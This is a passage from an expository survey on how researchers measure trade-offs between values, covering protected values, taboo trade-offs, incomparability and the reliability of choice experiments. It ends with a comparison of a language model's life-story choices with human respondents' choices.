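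The clearest sign that two values are complements comes from the poverty survey, where many people refused a tenfold increase in their remaining years if they had to spend them poor. For these people, more years can't make up for too little income. The survey did not estimate an elasticity, and a smaller loss of income might be much easier to offset. Two values can be easy to substitute when both are plentiful but hard to substitute near some minimum. A CES function cannot represent this change in substitutability.

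An average rate of exchange can also describe individuals poorly. In the poverty survey, half of the respondents had a θ of at least 0.95, but the mean was 0.71, so the other half must have averaged between 0.42 and 0.47. At that rate, they would accept a little over two years in poverty for one year of life. For the life stories, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for noise in the answers, an average of 20 percent of people truly prefer the less popular story in a pair.

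Demographics explain little of this disagreement. Median θ was between 0.94 and 0.97 in every group that Decerf and colleagues compared, including groups defined by age, gender and education. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found large differences in preferences within demographic groups but not between them. Political party matters more, though both Republicans and Democrats would give up a substantial amount of income for equality. Republicans would give up $2,029 of average income to lower the 90/10 ratio by one unit, and Democrats would give up $1,220 more.

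## What if people refuse to trade one value for another?

Researchers who use budget experiments and conjoint surveys assume that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. Many people deny this about the things they care about most, saying, for example, that no sum of money would justify letting a species die out. A person may refuse a trade because they always put one value ahead of the other, accept no trade below a certain minimum, object to the question, or cannot compare the two values.

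### Four kinds of refusal

Suppose a survey asks people to choose between road plans that save different numbers of lives and cost different amounts of tax. A respondent with a lexicographic order always chooses the plan that saves more lives and considers the tax only to break a tie. If the plans differ by at least one life and at most €500 in tax, her answers are all consistent with any rate above €500 per life. If the tax differed by up to €5,000, the rate would have to be above €5,000. Fitting a logit model to her answers together with other people's will give a finite rate, but that rate depends partly on the tax amounts the researcher chose. In a budget experiment she would spend everything on one value, so her choices would provide no information about σ.

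No utility function can represent a lexicographic order if both values vary continuously, because each level of the first value would need its own interval of utility numbers, and there are more levels than separate intervals. Averages are also a problem, because one person with an infinite willingness to pay makes the average infinite, whatever everyone else says, as Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the respondents refuse.

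A respondent with a threshold trades normally until one value falls to some minimum, then refuses to give up any more of it. If the survey shows only options well above the minimum, a CES function will fit her answers but wrongly predict that some finite gain in the other value would persuade her to cross it. If the survey includes options near the minimum, the single σ will be too low for options far above it and too high for those close to it.

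Someone who objects to the trade may skip the question or reject every offer that mentions money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked for the monetary worth of their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive. If the researcher drops these respondents, the sample loses people who may care the most, and the average rate will probably be too low. Keeping them also distorts the estimate, because their answers don't change with price, so the coefficient on money shrinks and willingness to pay looks far too high.

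A person who can't compare two options may pick either one when a survey forces a choice. If these choices split evenly, a logit model assigns the options equal utility, as if people had judged them equally good.

### Rules about actions

Psychologists call a value protected if people say that nobody should trade it for certain other values at any rate of exchange. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments of outcomes. Lim and Baron describe one of Baron and Spranca's questions, in which respondents could buy the last share of a special stock offer in a company that did something they objected to. If they didn't buy it, someone else would, and the purchase would not affect the price. People with protected values tended to think buying the share was wrong even though refusing would change nothing.

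Lim and Baron found the same features, including insensitivity to quantity, among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Someone who thinks destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one has no indifference curve between forest and income, because the amount of forest doesn't matter to her. The answers also depend on how the researcher describes the trade. In *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), Ritov and Baron found that some people will sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but are less willing to do so for a gain.

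In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone else makes such a trade. They asked students from campus political groups to judge various purchases, and combined the answers into a seven-point scale of moral outrage. Ordinary purchases such as food or a house averaged 2.68. Buying and selling votes, body organs or adoption rights averaged 4.48, though libertarians hardly objected.

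In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy with a $1 million liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when the director quickly chose the boy, and highest, at 5.71, when he chose the other needs after long thought. When he chose the boy after long thought, outrage was still 3.43. When the choice was between two boys and only one liver, long thought made people less critical. So people objected to weighing a life against money, not only to the wrong decision. But the experiment used only one sum, so it can't show whether anyone's rate of exchange was infinite.

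### Does the refusal last?

Baron and Leshner tested how firm protected values are in seven experiments. In the first, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. The students called 57 percent of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for exceptions, the students thought of one for about half of these actions, but changed their answer for only about 10 percent.

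In a later experiment, asking people to imagine a benefit large enough to justify an exception reduced the share of protected values from 48 to 34 percent, while the share stayed at about 46 percent among comparison values that nobody challenged. Most of the exceptions traded a value against itself, such as letting one species die out to save others. Among people with protected values, the researchers counted 20 exceptions of this kind and only nine that traded the value for something else, and only the second kind is evidence of substitution between values.

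Small probabilities had a larger effect. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some consumers or drive wild species extinct. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. "Protected" means the respondent had said the wheat was unacceptable if it did any harm, or even if it did none.

| Chance of harm | Approval, protected | Approval, not protected |
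|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If a harm were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be too, so nobody with an absolute value against it should approve a policy that risks it. Baron and Leshner add that a government that repeatedly takes a 10 percent chance of losing a species will lose one in about 10 percent of cases. They acknowledge that people may approve such policies at very low probabilities because they treat those probabilities as zero. They therefore also varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125, and people with protected values responded to the number about as much as others did.

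They suggest measuring trade-offs with small amounts and extrapolating to larger ones, but leave open whether respondents would accept the extrapolation. The extrapolation also requires a formula for how the trade-off rate changes, and that formula contains σ. People with protected values also resist some kinds of pressure. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) reports an experiment on environmental choices in which describing outcomes positively or negatively affected the choices of people with few protected values but not those of people with strong ones.

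### Penalties and ignored attributes

Some people will make a taboo trade, such as accepting more deaths for lower taxes, but dislike doing so. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added this dislike to a logit model:

V = (weighted sum of the attributes) + τ·I

The indicator I is 1 if a plan makes a "sacred" attribute worse while improving a "secular" one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. Spending money to save lives incurs no penalty because I is 0 in that case.

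In one study, 99 Dutch car commuters said whether they supported 16 transport plans, each of which raised or lowered a car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The estimated penalty for making a taboo trade was −0.44, with a standard error of 0.23, so it was barely distinguishable from zero. In the standard model, which has no such penalty, the published coefficients imply that a tax cut of about €48 per car owner offsets one more death. In the model with the penalty, the tax cut needed is about €39 per death, plus a fixed amount of about €125 for making a taboo trade at all. Because the standard model has no fixed amount, part of it is included in that model's figure for each death.

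The penalty may measure more than aversion. When Chorus and colleagues let it vary between people, its average was −0.65 and its standard deviation was 1.53. Under the normal distribution they assumed, those estimates imply that about a third of respondents enjoy taboo trades, which is hard to believe.

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) found a larger distortion in a survey of 708 Dutch adults about health insurance. The standard model implied that people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. When the model included penalties, the figure was €0.57, plus €20.26 a month to avoid a policy that lowered premiums but led to more deaths. In a second survey, on organ transplants, the average penalty was not distinguishable from zero.

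The insurance policies in Smeele and colleagues' study had only two attributes, deaths and premiums, so every choice that involved a trade-off was a taboo one. The model could separate the penalty from the weight of a death only by assuming that utility is linear. If the first deaths matter more than later ones, this difference can appear as a penalty in a linear model. The researchers also tried models without the linear assumption, but these fit no better. When they sorted respondents into groups, they set the penalty to zero wherever it came out significantly positive, reasoning that a liking for taboo trades contradicts the theory. Their group results therefore can't show whether some groups liked taboo trades, which would have been evidence against the theory.

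Other respondents ignore an attribute. Suppose half of a sample ignores the premium, while the other half would pay €2 for a health benefit. If both halves care equally about the benefit and the effects are small, pooling them in one logit model will roughly halve the coefficient on the premium and give an estimated willingness to pay of about €4, which isn't accurate for either half.

Someone who ignores the premium and someone with a lexicographic order will both choose the policy with fewer deaths every time. A researcher can tell them apart by offering two policies with equal deaths and different premiums. The person with the lexicographic order will take the cheaper one, while the other person will choose at random. But the test doesn't show why someone ignores the premium. The person may consider money irrelevant when lives are at stake, or may just want to finish the survey.

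### Are some options impossible to compare?

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to compare can be part of what it means to hold a value. His argument, applied to friendship, has these steps:

1. Being a friend partly consists in refusing to put a price on the friendship.
2. Someone who judges that a certain sum is worth as much as a friendship doesn't meet this condition.
3. So anyone who makes the comparison no longer has the kind of friendship in question.

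Tetlock and colleagues use this idea to explain why people get angrier the longer they think about a taboo trade. It also fits an example from Chorus and colleagues, in which someone might gladly travel for an hour to see a friend and might pay €20 to avoid an hour of travel, yet few people would pay the friend €20 to make the trip instead. The argument shows that some comparisons are inappropriate, but a rate of exchange may still exist. A person who would never name a price for a friendship may still take a better-paid job in a distant city and see the friend less.

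A different argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has developed, does not depend on whether comparing is appropriate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give an example that suits it. A person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The small-improvement argument goes as follows:

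1. Staying is not better than moving, and moving is not better than staying.
2. Staying with an extra $100 is better than staying without it.
3. Staying with an extra $100 is still not better than moving.
4. If staying and moving were equally good, anything better than staying would also be better than moving.

The last three premises imply that the options are not equally good, and the first rules out either being better. So none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them. Raz used the same pattern as a mark of incommensurability. Chang concludes that the options can still be compared, because they are "on a par", which she counts as a fourth relation.

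Critics reject the first and third premises. They say one option may be better without the person knowing which. Chang replies that ignorance seems unlikely in some cases, such as when someone drinking a cup of coffee and a cup of tea compares how they taste. The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that "better" is vague, so the claim that staying is better is neither true nor false, just as the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald may be neither. Chang answers that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulating an answer, but that doing the same with a hard choice would leave something unresolved.

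Choices alone can't show which of these views is right. Suppose people split evenly between staying and moving, and 95 percent prefer staying with the extra $100 to staying without it. A simple logit model predicts that 95 percent will then also prefer staying with the extra $100 to moving. If people still split almost evenly between those two options, the model is wrong, but parity, vagueness and ignorance all predict this result. Ordinary noise can also produce it, since two versions of staying are easier to compare than staying and moving.

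### The case against utility functions

AI developers often infer what people want by fitting a utility function, or a similar reward function, to human choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any two utilities are either equal or unequal, so the function always rates one option higher or both the same. It cannot represent what they call a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. They credit Chang, among others, with the point that using a utility function assumes that no such gaps exist, and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. They conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation of human preferences.

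How good the approximation is depends on how wide the gaps are, not just on whether they exist. Rates of exchange can still be useful when there are gaps. Suppose a town resident is sure that a point of equality is worth between $1,000 and $3,000 of average income, but can't be more precise. She will reject a ten-point fall in equality if average income rises by $8,000, and accept it if income rises by $35,000. At $20,000 she has no preference, and an extra $100 doesn't give her one. Her preferences correspond to a range of rates instead of a single rate.

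Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formats that can represent such gaps. One, interval-valued utility, gives each option a range of scores. In its simplest form, a person prefers one option to another only if the two ranges don't overlap. This form handles the choice between staying and moving, but not the choice between staying and staying with $100 more, because those two ranges almost certainly overlap. Another format keeps a separate score for each value. It ranks the extra $100 correctly, but without further rules it can't rank one option above another that scores higher on even one value, however favorable the trade-off.

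Another proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines those evaluations where possible, and then decides. On this view, a rate of exchange describes how the person combines the values in one context, but not their reasons for doing so.

### Trading above a minimum

Thresholds are easier to add to a utility function. The Stone–Geary function, named after the economists Richard Stone and Roy Geary, subtracts a minimum m from a value before weighing it. With a minimum for only one of two values, it is

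U = (x−m)^a·y^(1−a)

The rate of exchange is [a/(1−a)]·y/(x−m), which grows without limit as x approaches m. The elasticity along an indifference curve is

σ = 1 − (1−a)·m/x

The elasticity of substitution, σ, falls to *a* at the minimum and rises toward 1 far above it. If both values have a minimum, σ falls to zero when both are at their minimums.

Suppose a resident weights equality and average income equally and has a minimum of 20 points for equality. The towns in this table are all equally good to her:

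| Equality score | Average income | Income given up per point of equality | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $25,000 | $417 | 0.88 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $1,667 | 0.80 |
| 30 | $150,000 | $15,000 | 0.67 |
| 25 | $300,000 | $60,000 | 0.60 |
| 21 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | 0.52 |
| 20 | No amount is enough | No limit | – |

A CES function fitted to the towns with scores of 50 and 80 would have a σ of about 0.84. It would predict that an average income of about $370,000 makes up for a fall to 20 points, but in fact no income does.

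The Stone–Geary function therefore accounts for people who trade normally until they reach a minimum, provided the survey includes options close to it. As before, σ depends on where the scale starts, so a researcher who counts only the points above 20 would find a σ of 1 everywhere. The function also doesn't rank towns below the minimum, where residents presumably still prefer a score of 15 to one of 10. It doesn't fit someone with a lexicographic order, who would refuse the $1.5 million as well. Because it ranks every pair of towns above the minimum, it can't represent preferential gaps either.

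U is zero at the minimum, so someone who maximizes expected U will accept a small enough chance of ending up there. The logarithm of U ranks all the towns above the minimum in the same order, but it falls to minus infinity at the minimum, so someone who maximizes the expected logarithm would reject even a chance of one in ten million. We can tell these two people apart only by their choices between risks, like those about the wheat.

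## How reliable are the estimates?

People who are willing to trade one value for another still make mistakes, change their minds and give survey answers that don't match what they would do in real life. Some of these errors distort only the rate of exchange, some distort only σ, and a few distort both.

### Random answers to paired choices

About four weeks after the first round of the life-story survey, returning respondents saw one of their pairs again. Abdel Haq and colleagues report that people chose the same story 74 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.49 between first and second answers. Two different people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time.

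One way to interpret the 74 percent is to suppose that a respondent picks at random with probability r and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Both of her answers follow the preference with probability (1−r)², and then they always agree. Otherwise they agree half the time. So

agreement = 1/2 + (1−r)²/2

and an agreement of 74 percent gives an r of about 0.30. People behaved as if they answered at random 30 percent of the time.

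As in the earlier conjoint example, noise like this has little effect on a rate of exchange. If 30 percent of answers are random, effects of 10 and 20 percentage points shrink to 7 and 14, and the second is still twice the first. Abdel Haq and colleagues rely on this when they divide one coefficient by another in their linear model. In an ordinary logit model, which has no term for random answers, the ratio stays only approximately the same. The ratio is not preserved if people are careless about one attribute and careful about another.

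Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured the same kind of noise over a few minutes instead of four weeks. They reran eight published conjoint studies in political science with new respondents and added a final question that repeated the first with left and right reversed. On average, 77 percent of answers matched, ranging from 73 to 81 percent across the eight studies. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

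Let q be the probability that an answer is the opposite of the person's true preference. Half of all random answers are right by chance, so q is half of r. The two answers agree with probability 1 − 2q(1−q), so 77 percent agreement means q is about 0.13. Every average marginal component effect (AMCE) then shrinks to 1 − 2q, or 73 percent, of its true size. Dividing by 1 − 2q corrects for this and turns an estimated effect of 10 percentage points into one of about 13.6.

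The correction can't change a rate of exchange within a group, because it divides both effects by the same number. It matters when researchers compare effects between groups. Suppose a feature of a candidate has a true effect of 20 points among both young and old voters, but old voters give the same answer twice 82 percent of the time and young voters only 68 percent. The survey will show effects of 16 points for old voters and 12 for young voters, so the young voters will seem to care less. In a study of attitudes to immigration, Clayton and colleagues found that men and women appeared to differ by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization, but the difference shrank to half a point after the correction. Across 1,870 such comparisons, the correction enlarged 82 percent of the differences, reduced 12 percent and reversed 5 percent.

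Researchers can estimate q for an old survey that repeated no questions. They take pairs of questions that the same person answered, plot how often the answers agree against the number of attributes on which the questions differ, and extend the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result came close to the direct estimate.

Random answers to paired choices don't bias σ much either. They favor neither option, so the pairs that split respondents evenly stay the same, and those pairs trace out the indifference curve. But estimating σ takes far more data than estimating a rate, because σ depends on the difference between two rates. Suppose a survey measures the rate at two points, each to within about 30 percent, and the true σ is 1. If the ratio of the two values quadruples between the points, the estimate of σ will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.4. If the ratio rises by only 50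 percent, the interval runs from 0.5 to infinity.

### Random answers in budget experiments

Someone who picks a point at random on a budget line spends, on average, half of the budget on each payoff, whatever the prices are. A person with equally weighted Cobb–Douglas preferences would choose that split on purpose, so random answers in a budget experiment look like evidence that σ is 1 and a is 0.5.

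Ada, Ben and Cleo are the three invented participants who each divided $90 with a stranger. The next table shows the average share they would keep if 30 percent of their choices were random, and the σ a researcher would calculate from the first and last prices.

| Participant | True σ | Share kept when a dollar for the stranger costs $0.25 | It costs $1 | It costs $4 | Apparent σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
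| Ada | 0.5 | 77% | 71% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Ben | 1 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 | 50% | 71% | 81% | 1.52 |

The estimates of σ for Ada and Cleo both move about halfway toward Ben's. Ben's own σ estimate is unaffected, but his estimated rate of exchange changes. With equal payoffs, he would give up $4 of the stranger's money for one more dollar of his own, but the estimate from the noisy data is $2.45. So random answers distort the estimated rate in a budget experiment but not in a survey of pairs.

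Noise pulls elasticity estimates toward 1, the Cobb–Douglas value, and the median estimates from dictator games lie on either side of it, at 1.17 for students and 0.84 for a broader American sample. Some of the people whom researchers class as close to Cobb–Douglas may have been inattentive. Researchers usually guard against this by excluding participants whose choices badly violate GARP, as the 2005 student experiment did. This removes people who chose mostly at random but keeps those who did so occasionally. Adding an explicit share of random choices to the statistical model would account for both groups.

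Milder errors, in which people aim for the right point and miss it slightly, cause less bias but still reduce the precision of σ more than that of the weight. Inukai and colleagues simulated 52,800 participants with known preferences, each making 50 choices, and tried to recover those preferences from the choices. When the typical error was 10 percent of the budget, they could usually distinguish weights that were 0.1 apart. On their scale for substitutability, which also runs from 0 to 1, they needed a gap of about 0.2, which is enough to distinguish a σ of 1 from 1.8 or 0.57, but not from 1.3. For participants who kept 90 percent or more, the estimates of substitutability were severely biased and erratic. Inukai and colleagues suggest excluding such people from any analysis of σ, with a cutoff that suits the study.

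### Do people keep the same preferences?

People may also change an answer because they have changed their minds. The surveys above suggest that this accounts for the smaller share of changed answers over a few weeks. People matched their own earlier answers 77 percent of the time after a few minutes in Clayton and colleagues' eight studies, 80 percent after about a week in another of their surveys, and 74 percent after four weeks in the life-story survey. These surveys differed in subject and respondents, but if preferences changed quickly, agreement should have been much lower after the longer gaps.

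Moral choices are about as unstable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had waited. Over two weeks, 52 people answered the same six questions in up to ten sessions, mixed in with dozens of other questions. They chose the patient they most often favored more than 99 percent of the time on the three easy questions and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial ones. At that rate, a person's answers to a controversial question on any two occasions would match about 80 percent of the time. Only five people never changed an answer.

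Carelessness doesn't explain these changes well. On the controversial questions, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one question). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, used those weights to score the patients, and found that people changed their answers most when the two patients' scores were similar. A random utility model predicts this, because someone who is nearly indifferent should choose each option about half the time. Such a person has no true answer that a correction could recover.

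This conflicts with a finding that Clayton and colleagues use to justify their correction, that reliability hardly depends on which options people see. They tested 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and the pairs with the most reliable answers in one sample were not clearly the most reliable in the other. But if people gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time on every question, no option could be chosen more than 87 percent of the time, and in the kidney study more than 99 percent chose the same patient on the easy questions. Most likely, ordinary conjoint surveys contain few pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, and a pair that is hard for one respondent is easy for another, so the differences average out. If so, a single correction is reasonable for average effects, but not for predicting answers to very easy or very hard questions.

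Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people's weights changed. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83 percent of pairs. This is closer to the 78 percent agreement between models of different people than to the 89 percent for a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule. Even the simulated person's models sometimes disagreed, so some disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. The models of different people had more data because they used all of each person's sessions.

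A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found more variety. The 404 people it analyzed, who each completed at least three sessions of kidney choices, changed between 6 and 20 percent of their answers, depending on the question. Over the sessions, the more stable people tended to give more weight to their most important feature and less to the others, which changed their rates of exchange. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people were learning what they cared about or getting tired.

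The least stable people seemed to keep changing their weights throughout. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only go up, and noise alone would raise it. Prediction errors are better evidence that the instability matters. When a model was trained on 80 percent of a person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

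Some changes of mind have reasons behind them, but would be counted as noise in a survey that records only choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people explained aloud their choices about who should receive a kidney. When an interviewer asked why, two of them changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

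Estimates from many choices are more stable over years than single answers. Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, gave the same Americans the 50-budget dictator game twice, three years apart. Their preferences in 2013 strongly predicted their preferences in 2016, both in how they weighed themselves against others and in how they traded off equality against efficiency. Fifty choices average out much of the noise that makes a single answer unreliable. But people whose household income rose became more self-interested, and people who voted for the Democratic candidate in both 2012 and 2016 became more focused on equality. An estimate of σ can therefore describe a person for several years, but a large change in circumstances is a reason to measure it again.

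### Do hypothetical choices match real ones?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. If the town resident from the first section says she would give up $1,500 for a point of equality but would really give up only $1,000, the estimated rate of exchange is 50 percent too high. Collecting more answers won't fix this, because the error doesn't average out.

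If someone exaggerates every rate by the same proportion, the estimated rates will be wrong but the estimate of σ won't change, as when Ben answered randomly. In the example, her true rate rises from $1,000 to $4,000 when the ratio of income to equality quadruples, so σ is 1. If she overstates both rates by half, she will say $1,500 and $6,000. The rate still quadruples, so σ still appears to be 1. But if she overstates the first by half and doubles the second, she will say $1,500 and $8,000, and σ will appear to be 0.83.

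The best-known test of conjoint surveys against real behavior comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on individual citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared these votes with surveys in which people from the same population judged invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of the attributes were on average within about two percentage points of their effects in the real votes. Clayton and colleagues cite this study as evidence that conjoint results carry over to the real world, and *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later Swiss survey about foreign aid, relies on validation work of this kind to justify its design.

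The test supports conjoint estimates of how much one attribute matters relative to another. It provides much less evidence about σ, because most of the attributes were categories, such as an applicant's country of origin, rather than quantities that can become scarce. The setting also made survey answers more likely to match votes, because a decision on someone else's citizenship has little effect on the voter, who therefore had little reason to answer the survey differently. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that, in theory, intentions should match behavior more closely when the personal risk is low. Questions about giving up one's own income or years of life don't have this advantage.

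Dictator games involve real money, but only small amounts. Fisman and colleagues found that estimates of ρ predict how people vote. This tests whether the game ranks people correctly, but it doesn't show that a σ of 0.84 between one's own money and a stranger's applies to tax policy.

### Framing and insensitivity to scope

Two questions about the same trade-off can produce different answers. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects estimates of curvature, the speed at which extra income loses its value. They asked Americans by telephone whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family with the respondent's own income than a larger sum would to a family with twice that income. If the value of an extra dollar falls as income^(−γ), the two sums are equally valuable when the larger one is $1,000 × 2^γ. Someone who thinks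 the $1,000 would make a bigger difference than $2,000, but not than $4,000, has a γ between 1 and 2. If we add up the two families' utilities, σ between their incomes is 1/γ, which for this person is between 0.5 and 1.

A second version compared a family that had the respondent's income with a family that had half of it. The two versions should give the same estimates if γ is constant, but the distributions differed. People with a high γ in one version still tended to have a high γ in the other, with a correlation of 0.84. Kimball and colleagues got a similar result from two sets of questions about risky jobs. Framing apparently shifts everyone's σ together and largely preserves the differences between people.

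Curvature also differed greatly between trade-offs. The median γ ranged from 0.6 for moving purchases between years to 13.2 for giving money to grown-up children. If γ is read as 1/σ, the elasticity σ ranges from 1.7 down to less than 0.1. Researchers therefore can't measure σ for the trade-off that is easiest to ask about and use it for the rest.

Kimball and colleagues called people again after six months and treated the part of their answers that changed as response error. Without this step, this error would have made people look more different from one another than they are.

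Insensitivity to scope is a failure to respond to amounts. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, a bird is worth 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. The rate of exchange thus depends almost entirely on the number the researcher chose to ask about. (The survey also told people that even the largest number was only about 2 percent of the bird population, so the three losses may have seemed equally small.)

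Insensitivity to quantity can bias estimates of σ because it looks like rapidly diminishing value. If people would really pay in proportion to the number of birds, birds and money are perfect substitutes, but answers that barely change with the number of birds would make them appear much harder to substitute. Ignoring the amount of money has the opposite effect, which is a concern in the studies of nature. To detect either problem, researchers need to vary both amounts widely and check that the answers change.

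### When a group looks like one person

Even perfect answers can give the wrong σ if a researcher pools people who disagree. Suppose ten residents of the town each decide how to divide $100 of public money between home nursing and tutoring. All ten treat nursing and tutoring as perfect substitutes, but at different rates. An hour of nursing is worth eight hours of tutoring to two of them, two hours to three others, half an hour to another three and an eighth of an hour to the last two. Tutoring costs $10 an hour, and the price of nursing depends on a grant.

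Each resident spends everything on whichever service is the better buy for them:

| Price of an hour of nursing | Residents who choose nursing | Hours of nursing | Hours of tutoring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 8 | 320 | 20 | 16 |
| $10 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| $40 | 2 | 5 | 80 | 1/16 |

The ratio falls to a sixteenth whenever the price quadruples, so σ is ln 16/ln 4 = 2. The totals perfectly fit a CES function with equal weights and this moderate elasticity, even though each resident's own σ is infinite.

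The imaginary person who represents the group would make poor decisions on its behalf. With a σ of 2, this person would consider 50 hours of each service as good as 200 hours of nursing alone. The residents would need 56, 75, 150 or 450 hours of nursing to consider the two options equally good. Such differences between people may be why Andreoni and Miller's pooled estimate of σ was only 3.02 for students whose choices resembled perfect substitutes.

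Pooling has less effect on σ in surveys of pairs. If every respondent treats the two values as perfect substitutes, each one's choice depends only on the differences between the options, so the group's choices won't show a rate that changes with scarcity. The average rate can still misrepresent people who disagree. In both kinds of study, the remedy is to collect enough choices from each person to estimate their preferences individually, or at least to group people with similar rates. Combining one person's sessions can distort σ in the same way if their preferences change between sessions.

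### The warning from capital and labor

Economists have estimated σ between capital and labor far more often than any other elasticity of substitution. *Measuring capital-labor substitution* (Sebastian Gechert, Tomas Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb–Douglas function look like a good approximation. Correcting for publication bias and for questionable methods, such as relying on differences between countries, lowered the average to 0.3. Publication bias accounted for at least half of the drop.

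If capital per worker doubles, the ratio of wages to the return on capital roughly doubles when σ is 0.9 but rises tenfold when σ is 0.3.

Publication bias arises because researchers are more likely to report results that look sensible and statistically significant. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets one will probably suspect a mistake and try another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount raises less suspicion. The published average therefore rises, especially among small, imprecise studies.

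Studies of values could be biased in the other direction. Those that use willingness to pay for nature estimate 1/σ, the effect of income on willingness to pay, so a preference for publishing clear positive effects would make 1/σ too high and σ too low. Most pairs of values have too few estimates to test for publication bias. Since 121 studies of two measurable inputs could be wrong by a factor of three on average, the result of a single study of equality and income should be treated as very uncertain.

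### Errors and remedies

The directions in this table are the usual ones, and a particular study can differ.

| Error | Effect on the rate of exchange | Effect on σ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers to paired choices | Little bias, less precision | Little bias, much less precision | Repeat a question to measure the noise, and include options with very different ratios of the two values |
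| Random allocations of a budget | Moves toward equal spending | Moves toward 1 | Exclude very inconsistent participants, and include random choices in the model |
| Changes of mind | Goes out of date | Goes out of date, and pooling sessions distorts it | Retest people, and ask for their reasons |
| Hypothetical bias | Often too high when people state what they would pay | None if the exaggeration is proportional | Use real stakes where possible, or compare with real decisions |
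| Framing | Either direction | Either direction, though differences between people largely survive | Ask about the same trade-off in several ways |
| Insensitivity to scope | Depends on the amount in the question | Too low if people ignore the amount of the value, too high if they ignore the amount of money | Vary both amounts widely |
| Pooling people who disagree | The average may describe nobody | Too low in budget data when people treat the values as near-perfect substitutes | Estimate each person's preferences separately |
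| Publication bias | Usually too large | Too high if studies estimate σ, too low if they estimate 1/σ | Register the analysis in advance and publish all results |

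## Do language models trade values at the rates people do?

A language model can answer thousands of choice questions at a fraction of the cost of a survey. If its answers implied the same rates of exchange as people's, researchers could use it to try out a survey before running it, or to study trade-offs that are hard to ask people about. The trade-offs models make by default also matter, because people increasingly let them book hotels, pick investments and make other choices on their behalf. To study both these defaults and how closely they match people's trade-offs, researchers have given models choices like those in human surveys and fitted the same kinds of utility function to the answers.

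### GPT-5.4 and the life stories

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2026, the same pairs of life stories that people had judged. In the direct version, the model had to answer immediately with a single letter, while in the reasoned version it could work through the stories first. The human results were still unpublished, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

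GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a random respondent's at 0.33 in the direct version and 0.36 in the reasoned version, compared with 0.22 between two respondents. The model's choices therefore predict which life a person will choose better than another respondent's choices do. The person's own answers from four weeks earlier predict it better still, with a correlation of 0.49.

The model's advantage over a second person could come from steadiness rather than insight, since people often answer as if at random. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate the two with a decomposition model:

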